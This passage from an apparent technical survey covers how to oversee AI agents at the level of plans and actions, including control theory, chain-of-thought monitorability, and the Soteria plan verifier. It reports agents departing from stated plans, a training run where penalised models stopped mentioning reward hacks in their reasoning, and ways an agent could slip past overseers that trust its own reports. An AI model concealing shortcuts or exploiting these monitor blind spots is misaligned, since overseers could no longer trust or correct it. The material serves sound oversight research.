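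Nothing stops an overseer from refusing events at one level and watching another. If the overseer of actions also sees subgoal starts, it can permit "delete" during the test cleanup and refuse it at any other time. Seeing more never hurts, since a supervisor can always ignore what it sees. (When designers build the upper-level model separately, they also have to ask whether histories that look alike there have look-alike counterparts in the full system, a condition that Komenda and Masopust call observation consistency.)

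Both of these overseers depend on the agent doing what its subgoal's name suggests. If the agent starts "clean up the test data" but opens the live database, both allow the deletion. A plant in which this can happen contains the history "start test cleanup, open live, delete". An overseer that doesn't see the agent open the database can't distinguish this history from a genuine test cleanup.

The same goes for a written plan. The overseer observes the agent writing it, but the steps in the plan haven't happened yet. Unless a program takes the agent through the plan step by step, the agent can still take any action it could have taken before writing it, even if the plan is formally verified.

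Reasoning is slightly different because it can also include information about the past. Many models write out a chain of thought as they work towards their next action. A release agent that has read the scanner's findings may mention them there, which would reveal the hidden incident to an overseer who reads the text. But to guarantee that the overseer can tell the two histories apart, the agent would have to mention the incident in every run where it matters.

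At the level of subgoals, much of what an overseer sees is text the model wrote, including any message that a subgoal is finished. But tool calls and their results pass through ordinary software, which can record them regardless of what the model writes.

### How well plans and reasoning match behavior

Experiments by Oota and colleagues showed that agents often depart from plans they have just written. Many of these departures may have been harmless, since a sensible agent changes its plan when a task turns out differently than expected. Even so, they show that the plan is a poor guide to what the agent will do.

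Researchers have tested models' reasoning by adding a hint at some answer to a question, then checking whether the model adopts that answer and whether it says in its reasoning that it used the hint. In a 2026 replication of work by Emmons and colleagues, Dhoot tested 11 models from six families this way. The models followed simple hints without saying so at well above the baseline rate, but followed hints that required computation at close to the baseline rate. One natural explanation is that a model can copy an answer silently but has to write out a long calculation to do it.

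This is encouraging for oversight of elaborate schemes but discouraging for the release example. An agent needs no calculation to publish despite an incident. It only has to ignore something it has read, so there is little reason to expect the decision to appear in its reasoning. However, hint tests use questions with answers, so it is a guess that tool-using agents behave the same way.

Training can make a model's reasoning more or less revealing. Earlier work had reported that reasoning becomes more faithful and informative early in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answers, even though nobody was aiming for this. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) compared several model families and training domains and found that the improvement isn't universal. It depends strongly on the training data, including its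 diversity.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), which sets out Google's approach to safety and security for that model, describes a case that went the other way. In a small training run that was not part of any production model, a penalty for reward hacks had accidentally applied to the reasoning as well. A reward hack is a shortcut that earns the reward without properly doing the task.

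Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from the model's safety card. Over the course of training, features typical of shortcuts became 26% more common in the model's solutions, while words about shortcuts became 61% less common in its reasoning. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the features are a fair measure of how many shortcuts the model took, the number it didn't mention roughly quadrupled.

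Google also looked at a comparable run with the reasoning removed from view, and the mentions stayed roughly constant. The penalty therefore probably caused the decline in mentions, although two small runs cannot show how large the effect would be elsewhere. A model can avoid a penalty on its reasoning by giving up the shortcut or by no longer writing about it, and the second may be easier to learn.

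For a supervisor, the starting rate matters as much as the increase. Before the penalty had any effect, the model's reasoning already failed to mention about one in nine of the shortcuts it took, so reasoning that mentioned no shortcut was never proof that the model had taken none.

The most advanced models are also becoming harder to oversee. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report on the UK AI Security Institute's tests of new models before their release. They conclude that many of the properties that let an overseer catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. For example, the models' visible reasoning is becoming less informative.

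### Plans as early warning

Plans and reasoning are still useful to an overseer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes monitoring a model's reasoning as potentially far more effective than monitoring its actions and outputs alone. In the release plant, for example, a clean release and a bad one consist of the same two calls, "upload" and "publish", so an overseer that reads only calls can't tell them apart. If the agent writes "the scan found a password, but the deadline is today" before it publishes, an overseer that reads its reasoning can spot the problem in time to refuse.

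An overseer can use an agent's written plan or reasoning to refuse more actions without weakening its safety guarantee. Suppose it already enforces a safety rule using only events that it sees reliably, and the designer adds a second check that refuses any action when the plan or reasoning looks suspicious. The extra refusals can only rule out some possible runs, so the rule still holds in the rest, no matter how often the text is misleading. But a false alarm may leave the agent stuck in the middle of a subgoal.

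The opposite use is dangerous. If the overseer permits "publish" because the agent has written that the scan was clean, the guarantee holds only if that statement is true. An agent that misread the scan report or lied about it would still be allowed to publish.

When the incident is hidden, the reliable supervisor refuses every release, which makes the second check redundant. A company that needs to ship software will probably instead let the agent publish unless its reasoning raises an alarm. This stops bad releases when the agent mentions the incident in its reasoning, but lets all the others through. If the company also trains the agent to avoid those alarms, Google's experience suggests that the agent will leave the incident out of its reasoning more often.

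## When a rule on plans also holds for actions

The supervisors so far came from models of the full plant, which include every tool call. A real agent may make hundreds of calls for one subgoal, so a designer would rather compute the supervisor from a short model that contains only the subgoals and a few milestones. But that supervisor has to control the real agent, which does many things the short model leaves out. A rule that works well in the short model might leave the real agent stuck or forbid far more than necessary.

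### The manager and the operator

In 1990, Zhong and Wonham described this arrangement as a manager and an operator. The operator controls the real plant and can refuse some of its events. The manager works with a smaller model, receives reports about the plant, and sends commands to the operator. Schmidt, Moor and Perk (2008) explain in *Nonblocking Hierarchical Control of Decentralized Discrete Event Systems* that the manager's control over the smaller model is only virtual and has to be translated into refusals in the real plant.

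The report is a function θ of the real history. Each new real event either leaves the report as it was or adds one event to it, so the manager never has to take anything back. Let E be the set of reports that the manager's supervisor allows, and L′ the set of histories that the real plant can generate under the operator. The hierarchy is consistent if

θ(L′) = E.

Zamani Fekri and Hashtrudi-Zad use this form in *Hierarchical Robust Supervisory Control of Discrete-Event Systems*. With it, the manager gets exactly the behavior the smaller model predicted. Wonham and colleagues write that without hierarchical consistency, the manager may be "chagrined" to find that the real plant does less than expected.

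This can happen in the release plant. Suppose the manager receives reports of every event except "upload", and the operator can refuse "start", "upload", "publish" and "abort". Zhong and Wonham treat a reported event as refusable if the operator can refuse at least one real event on the way to it from the previous report. The manager may therefore refuse "incident", which the operator can prevent by refusing "upload".

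If the manager forbids incidents and permits clean releases, the agent in the smaller model starts, publishes and is done. In the real plant, the operator can prevent the incident only by refusing the upload, which also stops the agent from publishing, so the agent completes at most the first step of the manager's plan.

This can happen even when a plant meets Zhong and Wonham's basic condition, output control consistency. The condition requires that wherever the plant makes a report, either every route there from the previous report contains a refusable event or none does. Each reported event is then clearly refusable or not, and the operator can achieve the largest controllable part of the histories whose reports the manager allows. The release plant meets this condition, but the largest controllable part is still less than the manager expected.

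The stronger condition, strict output control consistency, also rules out what Zhong and Wonham call partners. Two refusable reports are partners if they share an early refusable event and, after the operator permits that event, at least one of them can follow without giving the operator another chance to refuse. "Incident" and "publish" are partners because both follow "upload", and the operator can't refuse the incident after that. If a plant has no partners, then θ(L′) = E for every controllable E.

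One fix is to report the upload as well. The manager's model then shows that nobody can refuse an incident after an upload, so the manager no longer plans to permit an upload and then refuse the incident.

### Why safety carries over

Most later work uses a simpler report. The designer picks a set H of plan-level events, and Q(w) is the history w with all other events deleted. The overseer can refuse a plan-level event only if it can refuse the same event in the real plant, so "incident" is now uncontrollable for the manager too.

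The plan-level plant generates Q(L) and completes the tasks in Q(Lₘ). A plan-level rule K is a subset of Q(Lₘ). In the real plant, the rule becomes K ∥ Lₘ, the set of completed tasks w for which Q(w) is in K. The overseer enforces this rule by refusing a plan-level event whenever the manager would refuse it and permitting all other events.

Safety then carries over without further conditions. Suppose K is controllable in the plan-level plant, the real run has reached a history w with Q(w) in K̄, and an uncontrollable event u comes next.

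- If u is not in H, then Q(wu) = Q(w), which is still in K̄.
- If u is in H, then Q(w)u is a history of the plan-level plant, and controllability there puts it in K̄.

The argument assumes that the plan-level events accurately record what happened. If "publish" appears in the manager's report only when the agent writes that it has published, the report depends on what the agent writes as well as what it did, and an agent can break the rule by publishing and leaving that out. The software that executes the tool calls therefore has to produce the report.

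Two guarantees don't automatically carry over from plans to actions, and each needs its own condition. One is that the agent can finish, and the other is that the supervisor refuses no more than necessary.

### The observer property

The condition for finishing comes from Wong and Wonham (1996), in *Hierarchical control of discrete-event systems*. Q has the observer property if, for every history s in L and every t in Q(Lₘ) that begins with Q(s), there is a continuation u such that

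su ∈ Lₘ and Q(su) = t.

Whenever the plan-level model has a way to finish, the real plant has a matching way to finish from whatever state it is in.

To see that this prevents blocking, suppose a supervised run has reached s. Since Q(s) is in K̄, some completed plan t in K begins with Q(s). The observer property guarantees a real continuation u that completes t. After each step of u, the plan-level history is still a prefix of t, so the supervisor permits every step and the agent can finish.

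Let the plan level of the release example consist of "start", "done" and "abort", with three completed plans: the empty one, "start, done" and "start, abort". After the real history "start, upload, publish", the plan-level history is just "start", so the agent can still abort in the plan-level model. The observer property fails because the files are already public and the agent can't abort in the real plant.

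This causes no harm in the release plant, because nobody can refuse "done" and the agent can always finish that way. But suppose a release is done only once the manager signs it off, and the manager refuses all sign-offs during a code freeze. The plan-level model shows no problem, since an agent that has started can abort. The real agent may upload and publish the new version, and then be unable either to get the sign-off or to abort.

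Adding "publish" to the plan level restores the property. The manager's model then contains the history "start, publish", which only "done" can follow. During a code freeze, the computation therefore finds the dead end and blocks "publish". Adding "incident" without "publish" would not help, because the model would still show an incident and an abort as possible after a clean publication.

### Output and local control consistency

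The manager may refuse more than necessary, even if the agent can always finish. Suppose the plan level now contains every event except "upload", and the overseer can refuse "upload". The rule is that no release may run into an incident, and safety is the only requirement. In the plan-level model, an incident can directly follow "start" and nobody can refuse the incident, so the manager has to refuse "start". An overseer with the full model could let the agent start and refuse only the upload. If the subgoal began with writing release notes, refusing "start" would needlessly prevent the agent from writing them.

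For reports that only delete events, output control consistency takes a simpler form than Zhong and Wonham's. Suppose the real plant can generate sve, where e is an uncontrollable plan-level event and v contains all the lower-level events since the previous plan-level event. The condition requires every event in v to be uncontrollable, so no overseer can stop e in a way the manager doesn't know about.

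Schmidt and Breindl (2008), in *On Maximal Permissiveness of Hierarchical and Modular Supervisory Control Approaches*, found that this asks for more than it needs to. Their weaker condition is local control consistency. It requires that, for every history s in L and every uncontrollable plan-level event e with Q(s)e in Q(L), one of the following holds:

- no sequence v of lower-level events makes sve a history of the real plant;
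- some sequence v of uncontrollable lower-level events makes sve a history of the real plant.

So if e can come next at all, it can come without passing anything the overseer could refuse.

The two conditions differ when there are several routes to the same event. Suppose files can reach the staging server either through the agent's upload, which the overseer can refuse, or through an automatic sync, which it can't. Output control consistency fails because one route to the incident contains an event the overseer can refuse. Local control consistency holds because the sync could still lead to an incident if the overseer refused the upload.

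Schmidt and Breindl proved that either condition makes the plan-level supervisor maximally permissive for the real plant, provided the observer property holds and the supervised plant is nonblocking. The manager refuses something only because an uncontrollable event e could otherwise break the rule. The observer property ensures that if e is possible after the plan-level history, it is possible from every corresponding real history. Local control consistency ensures that it is possible there through uncontrollable events alone, so an overseer with the full model could not have prevented it either.

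### What the plan level has to show

The table gives results for four plan levels for the release agent. The overseer can refuse "start", "publish" and "abort" in every case. The last column is about the original rule, which is never to publish after an incident.

| Plan-level events | Observer property | Local control consistency | Can the manager state the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| start, done, abort | fails | fails | no |
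| start, publish, done, abort | holds | holds | no |
| start, publish, incident, done, abort | holds | holds only if the overseer cannot refuse "upload" | yes |
| all events | holds | holds | yes |

If a planner receives only reports that an executor has started, succeeded or given up, its plan level is the one in the first row. This level is the least useful of the four because a clean release and a bad one both appear as "start, done", and the model includes an abort that may no longer be possible.

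The model meets both conditions once "publish" is added, but the manager still can't tell a clean release from a bad one. The conditions only ensure correct results for rules that can be expressed with the model's events. The designer can't use them to decide which rules matter.

Adding "incident" as well lets the manager express the rule. If the overseer can refuse "upload", local control consistency fails, but this does not affect enforcement of this rule. The manager refuses "publish" after an incident and permits everything else, so all seven allowed histories remain possible, as they did when the overseer used the full model. The failure matters for rules such as the one against incidents, where the hidden upload was the last chance to intervene.

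A sound plan level therefore has to expose the consequential actions. It should include "publish" because publishing removes the option of aborting, and "incident" because the rule depends on it. It should also include "upload" if the overseer can refuse the upload and some rule might require that. It can leave out the individual file reads and edits before the upload, as long as they don't add or remove any option shown in the plan-level model.

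In a plant this small, adding "upload" restores the full model, so the abstraction makes it no smaller. Larger plants can have a milder form of this problem. Wonham and colleagues warn that refining the upper-level model until it is consistent may make it larger than the lower-level one. But Schmidt and colleagues show that abstractions suited to their method have fewer states than the original and take polynomial time to compute, whereas deleting events can in general take exponential time.

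Schmidt and Breindl pointed out in 2008 that a program can compute an abstraction with the observer property and local control consistency in polynomial time, so designers don't have to find one by hand. *Maximally Permissive Hierarchical Control of Decentralized Discrete Event Systems* (Schmidt and Breindl, 2011) applied this approach to a manufacturing system. The program can add events until both conditions hold, but the designer still has to supply the events that the rules mention.

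In systems with several workers, the plan level also needs to keep every event that two or more components share, such as a handover between two agents. Schmidt and colleagues do this, so they can shorten each component's model separately and combine the short models without building the full one. If the plan level left out a shared event, two components could conflict over it and block each other without the manager's model showing it.

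Leduc, Brandin and colleagues (2005), in *Hierarchical Interface-Based Supervisory Control*, instead fix an interface between the levels in advance and let them interact only through it. Each consistency condition involves only one level, so a designer can check the planner and the executor separately. For language-model agents, the designer would have to fix the set of requests and answers that the two can exchange, which is stricter than the free text that many planners send.

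### When the overseer also misses events

The manager's model can also be wrong about what the overseer can see. As before, P deletes unobservable events, now from plan-level histories as well as real ones. The real overseer may see events that the plan level leaves out, so two histories that look the same in the plan-level model may look different to the overseer.

Suppose the overseer of the release agent can't see incidents, but a scanner always writes a visible alert after an incident, before the agent can do anything else. The plan level contains every event except "upload" and "alert". In the plan-level model, "start" and "start, incident" look the same to the manager, so the rule against publishing after an incident isn't observable. The manager therefore has to refuse every release, while the real overseer could refuse "publish" after an alert.

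In 2011, Boutin, Komenda and colleagues, in *Hierarchical Control with Partial Observations*, introduced two conditions that exclude such cases. L is observation consistent if every pair of plan-level histories t and t′ with P(t) = P(t′) comes from some pair of real histories s and s′ with

P(s) = P(s′), where t = Q(s) and t′ = Q(s′).

Plan-level histories that look alike must have real versions that look alike. In the example, "start, publish" and "start, incident, publish" look alike, but every real version of the second contains an alert and no real version of the first does.

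Boutin and colleagues illustrate the condition with a small plant in which one of two unseen events, a or b, happens first, followed by a visible event c and then e. A rule that forbids e after a but allows it after b is unobservable at both levels. They then replace c on one branch with a different visible event, d. The real overseer can now enforce the rule, but the plan level contains neither c nor d, so the rule still looks unenforceable there.

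Their other condition, local observation consistency, concerns what can happen next. Take two real histories s and s′ that look alike, and a refusable plan-level event e that can come next after both Q(s) and Q(s′) in the plan-level model. The condition requires lower-level sequences v and v′ such that

P(v) = P(v′), sve ∈ L and s′v′e ∈ L.

The real plant must be able to reach e from both histories in ways that look alike. *Complexity of Local Observation Consistency in Discrete-Event Systems* (Masopust, 2026) describes this condition as the counterpart of the observer property for an overseer that misses events. The release plant with the alert also fails this condition. "Start, upload" and "start, upload, incident" look alike, but after the incident the agent can publish only once the alert has appeared, and no alert appears in a clean release.

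Boutin and colleagues combined these conditions into a transfer theorem. Suppose Q has the observer property and is locally control consistent, and L is observation consistent and locally observation consistent. Then K is controllable and observable in the plan-level plant if and only if K ∥ Lₘ is controllable and observable in the real plant. A designer can therefore tell from the short model alone whether a supervisor exists for the real agent. The conditions concern the plant, not the rule, so the designer needs to check them only once for all plan-level rules.

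The two observation conditions, observation consistency and its local form, are needed for only one direction of the theorem. Boutin and colleagues prove without them that a rule observable at the plan level is also observable in the real plant, as long as the rule and the plant don't block each other, which the observer property ensures. The conditions are needed for the converse, so that a rule the manager finds unenforceable really is unenforceable. If they fail, the manager may be too cautious, as in the alert example, but the rules it does enforce still hold.

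Local observation consistency is unnecessary if the overseer sees every event it can refuse. An overseer that sits between a model and its tools meets this condition for tool calls.

### When the rule needs cutting down

The transfer theorem tells the designer whether K itself is achievable. If it isn't, the designer may want its largest normal part, and Komenda and Masopust found that observation consistency doesn't guarantee that the plan-level computation finds the same one as a computation on the full plant. They therefore defined modified observation consistency. For every real history s in L and every plan-level history t′ in Q(L) with P(Q(s)) = P(t′), there must be a real history s′ in L such that

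Q(s′) = t′ and P(s′) = P(s).

Under ordinary observation consistency, the designer can choose both real histories so that they match. Here, someone else has already chosen s, and some version of t′ must look like s.

The release plant without the alert shows the difference. Suppose the overseer sees everything except the incident, and the plan level contains everything except "upload". The plant is observation consistent. For example, for "start" and "start, incident", the designer can choose "start, upload" and "start, upload, incident", which look alike. But the modified condition fails when s is "start" alone, because every incident comes after a visible upload, so no real history with an incident looks like s.

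This again affects the rule that no release may run into an incident. On the plan level, the overseer cannot distinguish "start" from the forbidden "start, incident", so the largest normal part contains only the empty history. In the full plant, it can distinguish "start" from every other history, so it can permit the start and refuse the upload. Komenda and Masopust proved that the two computations always agree under modified observation consistency.

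### Checking the conditions

A designer would like a program that checks whether a plant meets these conditions. Komenda and Masopust (2019), in *Conditions for Hierarchical Supervisory Control under Partial Observation*, announced that one exists for observation consistency. In their 2022 paper, they retracted this claim because the proof was incomplete, and showed that no such program exists for a kind of plant slightly more powerful than a finite automaton.

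Miao, Komenda and colleagues (2026), in *Supervisory Control under Partial Observation: Where Observation Consistency Becomes Decidable*, proved that checking observation consistency is undecidable for finite automata, which means that no program can give the right answer for every plant, however long it runs. The same is true of the modified condition, and both results hold even for deterministic plants with five events, of which two are observable and three are on the plan level.

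In the proof for the modified condition, each real history s has a visible record P(s) and a plan-level record Q(s). A possible visible record and a possible plan-level record are compatible if they agree on the events that both kinds of record keep. The modified condition holds exactly when every compatible pair comes from a single real history. If the two kinds of record have no events in common, every pair is compatible, so the condition holds exactly when the plant can produce every combination.

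The pairs that a finite automaton can produce in this way form what mathematicians call a rational relation, and it is undecidable whether a rational relation contains every possible pair. Miao and colleagues turn any such relation into a plant. The overseer sees the events 0 and 1, while the plan level keeps 2, 3 and a. The plant can generate the four numbered events in any order, but it can end with a only if the sequence so far encodes a pair in the relation. A plan-level record without a can go with any visible record. One that ends in a can go only with the visible records that the relation pairs with it. The modified condition requires these two sets to be the same, so it holds exactly when the relation contains every pair. A program that could check the condition could therefore solve a problem that no program can solve. (Miao and colleagues credit two AI systems, Claude and Codex,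 with independently suggesting the use of rational relations.)

Local observation consistency is much easier to check. Masopust gives a method that takes polynomial time if the plant is deterministic, meaning that a state and an event together determine the next state. The method lists the pairs of states that the plant can reach through histories with the same plan-level record or the same visible record, then tests what can follow from each pair. A plant with n states has at most n² such pairs. This result corrects a claim in the 2019 paper that deterministic plants are no easier to check than others.

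For nondeterministic plants, the program has to track sets of states. The problem becomes PSPACE-complete, and all known methods for solving it can take exponential time. A plant is nondeterministic if the model contains only the tool call and the unrecorded result determines the next state, so it helps to record each tool result as a separate event.

### Two simple tests and a rule for loops

Designers can often avoid the difficult check. Komenda and Masopust give two conditions, either of which guarantees both observation consistency and its modified form:

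- Every observable event is on the plan level.
- Every plan-level event is observable.

Checking these conditions only requires comparing the list of observable events with the list of plan-level events. If every observable event is on the plan level, the plan-level history determines everything the overseer sees, so when two plan-level histories look alike, the real histories behind them also look alike. If every plan-level event is observable, different plan-level histories never look alike.

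For an overseer that logs every tool call, the first condition would put every call on the plan level, which defeats the purpose of the abstraction. The second condition is more practical because the designer can build the plan level entirely from milestones that the surrounding software records. For the release agent, this means having the scanner report incidents to the overseer.

A similar test exists for systems with several components. *Supervisory Control of Modular Discrete-Event Systems under Partial Observation* (Komenda and Masopust, 2023) proves that if all shared events are observable, the designer can compute a normal supervisor for each component separately and lose nothing compared with a single supervisor for the whole system. The paper demonstrates this on the patient table of an MRI scanner. For a team of agents, the condition would require every handover to be visible to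 the overseer.

Sometimes a plan level needs a hidden event, such as an incident that no sensor reports. For such cases, Miao and colleagues require only that every cycle in the plant contain an event that is both observable and on the plan level. A program can then check both observation consistency and the modified condition, but both problems are PSPACE-complete, even if at most three other events can occur between two such shared events. A program can check the cycle requirement in linear time by deleting all transitions with shared events and looking for any cycle that remains.

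The undecidability arises because either record can grow without limit while the other stays the same, and a finite program can't keep track of how they match up. If an agent keeps retrying a failed upload, for example, the overseer's log grows with every attempt while the plan-level history still contains only "start". If the agent keeps switching between subgoals that the overseer can't see, the plan-level history grows and the log doesn't. Requiring a shared event in every cycle solves this because it cuts both records into short blocks at the same places, and the program can compare them block by block.

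Every loop in an agent's behavior should therefore report a subgoal event that the overseer can see. A retry loop could report "attempt failed" on each pass, and a reason-and-act loop could report which subgoal it is working on. A tool-log entry that doesn't appear at the plan level isn't enough, nor is a change of plan that stays internal to the agent.

Following this advice makes the conditions checkable, but they can still fail. Miao and colleagues give an example in which each round of a loop consists of either a visible lower-level event a or a hidden plan-level event x, followed by a shared event c. Every round reports c, so the plant meets the requirement. On the plan level, "c" and "x, c" look alike because x is hidden. In the real plant, the overseer sees a before c in only one of the two cases, so observation consistency fails. A program would detect this, and the designer could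 fix it by adding a to the plan level.

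## Constraining subgoals before execution

An overseer can use a plan-level model that meets the consistency conditions to identify which subgoals are safe to permit. Few real agents have such a model, so researchers have looked for other ways to predict where a subgoal will lead. A program can verify a formal plan before the agent acts on it. A filter can estimate how likely each option is to stay safe and steer the agent towards the safer ones. Training can also teach the upper level to propose safe subgoals. Many products instead show the plan to a person, who approves it or sends it back.

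### Verifying a plan

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks the plans of language-model agents before they call any tool. Each domain is set up once. A language model reads the written policy, such as an airline's cancellation rules, and drafts formal rules, contracts for the tools and reusable sub-plans. People then correct the rules and contracts by hand. This took a few hours for each of three benchmarks and produced 24, 33 and 41 rules.

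A tool contract consists of a precondition on the tool's inputs and a postcondition on its result. A policy rule is a formula about the whole sequence of tool calls. One airline rule allows the agent to cancel a reservation only after a call has confirmed that the passenger has not yet flown any part of it. Rules can also restrict where data comes from, such as requiring that a refund amount come from a reservation the agent has looked up.

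The agent writes its plan as a guarded transition system, a graph whose nodes are stages of the task and whose edges each perform at most one action, usually a tool call. An edge can have a guard, a condition on the data collected so far that determines whether the agent may take that edge. In one example, a cancellation plan looks up the reservation and computes how long ago the customer booked it. If the booking is at most 24 hours old, the plan cancels it. Otherwise, the plan ends in a state called "not permitted". The verifier rejects this plan because it never checks whether the passenger has already flown.

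For each state s, the verifier keeps a formula R(s) that describes all the values the plan's variables could have there. After a tool call, it adds the tool's postcondition to the formula. It then checks three properties:

- **Tool contracts.** If an edge from s has guard g and calls a tool with precondition P, then R(s) ∧ g must imply P. The plan therefore never calls a tool with inputs the tool does not accept.
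- **Progress.** R(s) must be satisfiable, so that the plan has no branch that can never run. If the edges from s have guards g₁, …, gₙ, then R(s) must imply g₁ ∨ … ∨ gₙ, so that at least one edge is always open.
- **Policy compliance.** Every path to a final state must satisfy every policy rule. The verifier tests this on a log of the calls along the path, which includes their order, inputs and results.

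The progress check is stronger than nonblocking. Soteria rejects plans with loops, so a plan that always has an open edge must eventually reach a final state, as long as the executor follows the plan and the tools work as their contracts specify. Final states include those where the agent safely gives up. In the release example, a plan might upload the files, scan them and publish them if the scan is clean. This plan would fail the progress check until the planner added an edge for the case where the scan finds a password, such as an edge that aborts the release.

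However, the plan only covers outside events that appear in tool results. If an incident occurs just after the scan comes back clean, an agent following a verified plan will still publish.

When a plan fails a check, the verifier sends the planner a description of what went wrong, and the planner tries again up to eight times. If no attempt passes every check, the system proceeds with the best partially verified plan.

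### Contracts for sub-plans

A request to cancel a reservation and refund the customer involves two standard procedures. Soteria has a verified sub-plan for each, with its own contract. The cancellation contract guarantees that the reservation ends up either cancelled or unchanged. The parent plan calls each sub-plan like a tool, and the verifier relies on the sub-plan's contract without examining its steps.

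Sub-plans make plans much easier to write. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.4-mini produced a verified plan in 65 of 68 planning turns with sub-plans, compared with 38 of 60 without them. Sub-plans also reduced the median plan from 11 states to 8.

A rule that spans several sub-plans can be broken even when each sub-plan obeys it on its own. Suppose a rule allows one refund per conversation, and two sub-plans can each issue one. The parent can detect the conflict only if the sub-plans' contracts mention refunds. Like any plan-level model, the contracts must include the events that the rules cover.

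### What the runtime monitor adds

A verified plan offers protection only if the executor follows it. In Soteria's default mode, the executor is given the remaining steps as a flowchart but can call any tool, so a runtime monitor checks every call. The monitor adds the proposed call to the record of earlier ones and blocks it if the extended record would break a rule.

Soteria also has a strict mode, which requires a fully verified plan and permits only the calls that the plan allows at its current stage. He and colleagues illustrate the difference with a customer who wants to cancel one reservation and look up another. If the plan covers only the cancellation, strict mode blocks the lookup, while the default mode allows it because it breaks no rule. Approving the plan therefore constrains the agent only in strict mode. In the default mode, the plan is advisory and the guarantee comes from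 overseeing primitive actions.

That advice can help when the monitor blocks an action. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of tool-using agents in which safeguards stopped 94% of unsafe actions. But in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks correctly and without a violation, because they found other unsafe routes. Soteria's flowchart shows a blocked agent a permitted way to continue.

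A plan can also include required steps that a monitor cannot enforce by blocking actions. One benchmark rule requires the agent to read a file back after writing it. The verifier can require every successful path in the plan to include this step, but the monitor can only report at the end that it is missing.

He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks: 50 airline, 114 retail and 43 from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tool-use tasks. Soteria had no violations with any of the four models they used (GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6). Its success rate, counting only tasks completed without a violation, averaged 1.7 times that of the best alternative.

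To see which parts mattered, they added them one at a time on the airline tasks:

| Configuration | GPT-5.4-mini: violations | GPT-5.4-mini: success | Gemini 3 Flash: violations | Gemini 3 Flash: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 13 | 44% | 27 | 32% |
| With verification | 10 | 46% | 24 | 32% |
| With verification and sub-plans | 12 | 50% | 22 | 38% |
| With verification, sub-plans and monitor | 0 | 60% | 0 | 62% |

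Verification alone achieved little. It added one successful task (two percentage points) for GPT-5.4-mini and none for Gemini 3 Flash. The small drops in violations could easily be due to chance. When He and colleagues ran an unguarded GPT-5.4-mini five times on the same tasks, its violations had a standard deviation of 4.2.

Since nearly all plans with sub-plans passed verification, most of the 12 violations in GPT-5.4-mini's third row probably came from executors that did not follow their plans. This fits Oota and colleagues' findings about agents and their declared plans.

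With the monitor, the share of tasks Gemini 3 Flash completed without breaking a rule rose from 38% to 62%. The share it completed at all, including those where it broke a rule, was 62% both with and without the monitor, so the improvement came from fewer rule violations rather than more completed tasks.

The experiment never tests the monitor without a plan, so it cannot show how much of the final success rate depends on planning. The closest comparison is AgentSpec, an existing runtime monitor. He and colleagues translated the rules into another format for it, but it still let through 8 violations with GPT-5.4-mini and 14 with Gemini 3 Flash, so it wasn't enforcing quite the same thing. In the five-run test, where Soteria had only three planning retries, Soteria's success rate averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec's 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals.

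The retail tasks give better evidence that plans help. Without guardrails, Claude Opus 4.6 often looked up everything it needed and then transferred the customer to a human. It made the expected change in only 57% of the tasks that required one, but in all of them with Soteria. Its success rate was 90.4% with Soteria and at most 46.5% with any alternative. A monitor that only blocks calls would not by itself get an agent to make a change it has not attempted.

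He and colleagues scored the agents on the same rules that the monitor enforces, so the absence of violations shows that the monitor works, but not that the rules capture the airline's policy. They also corrected some rules and added missing ones while auditing the results. Translating policies into formal rules is difficult to automate. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning.

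Planning also costs money. On airline tasks, GPT-5.4-mini cost about 12.5 cents per task with Soteria and 3.1 cents without guardrails, because Soteria writes a new plan at every turn of the conversation. On the single-request Toolathlon tasks, which need only one plan, Soteria was often cheaper than the alternatives.

### Filtering options by predicted safety

Soteria needs a contract for every tool, but nobody can write a contract for a hazard like a slippery road. In Probabilistic Option Shielding, Ascari and colleagues instead let the agent learn from experience how safe each option is. The method extends shields that filter primitive actions. It starts from a program of safety rules that uses sensor readings to compute q(s, a), the probability that action a is safe in state s.

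For an option that starts in s and lasts T steps, they define the probability of staying safe as

V(s) = E[q(s₀, a₀) · q(s₁, a₁) · … · q(s_T₋₁, a_T₋₁)], with s₀ = s.

The product is the probability that every action in one run is safe, assuming the safety of each step is independent of the others once the run is known. The expectation E averages this probability over all possible runs of the option.

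This formula has a recursive form. Suppose the first action, a, leads to state s′. With probability β(s′), the option ends there, so no factors remain and the rest of the product is 1. Otherwise the option continues from s′, and the rest of the product averages V(s′). If p(s′ | s, a) is the probability of reaching s′, averaging over the first action and the next state gives

V(s) = Σₐ π(s, a) q(s, a) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [β(s′) + (1 − β(s′)) V(s′)].

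As an example, let the release subgoal be an option with two steps. The agent uploads the files, which is always safe. An incident then occurs with probability 0.2. If there is no incident, the agent publishes. If there is one, it publishes anyway half of the time and aborts the other half. Publishing after an incident has q = 0, and every other action has q = 1. The second action always ends the option, so

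- V(uploaded, no incident) = 1,
- V(uploaded, incident) = 0.5 · 0 + 0.5 · 1 = 0.5,
- V(start) = 1 · (0.8 · 1 + 0.2 · 0.5) = 0.9.

A shield that checks one step ahead gives the upload a safety value of 1, while the option shield accounts for the one release in ten that will go wrong.

If no option can run for more than N steps, the equation has exactly one solution, which a program can reach from any initial guess by applying the equation at most N times. This requires p, which the agent usually doesn't know. Ascari and colleagues therefore train a critic (a table or neural network that estimates V). After each observed step from s to s′, training moves the critic's estimate for s towards q(s, a)[β(s′) + (1 − β(s′)) V(s′)], using the critic's current estimate of V(s′).

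The shield then multiplies the probability of choosing each option by that option's safety and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Suppose the release agent would choose the release with probability 0.6 and a harmless documentation task with probability 0.4. With the shield, the release has probability

0.6 · 0.9 / (0.6 · 0.9 + 0.4 · 1) ≈ 0.57.

The chance of a bad release falls only from 6% to about 5.7%. The option shield excludes an option only if its estimated safety is zero, and if every option is dangerous, it still picks one. By contrast, an overseer that checks subgoals when they start must refuse every release to rule out bad ones. The shield works best when most options are either almost certainly safe or almost certainly unsafe.

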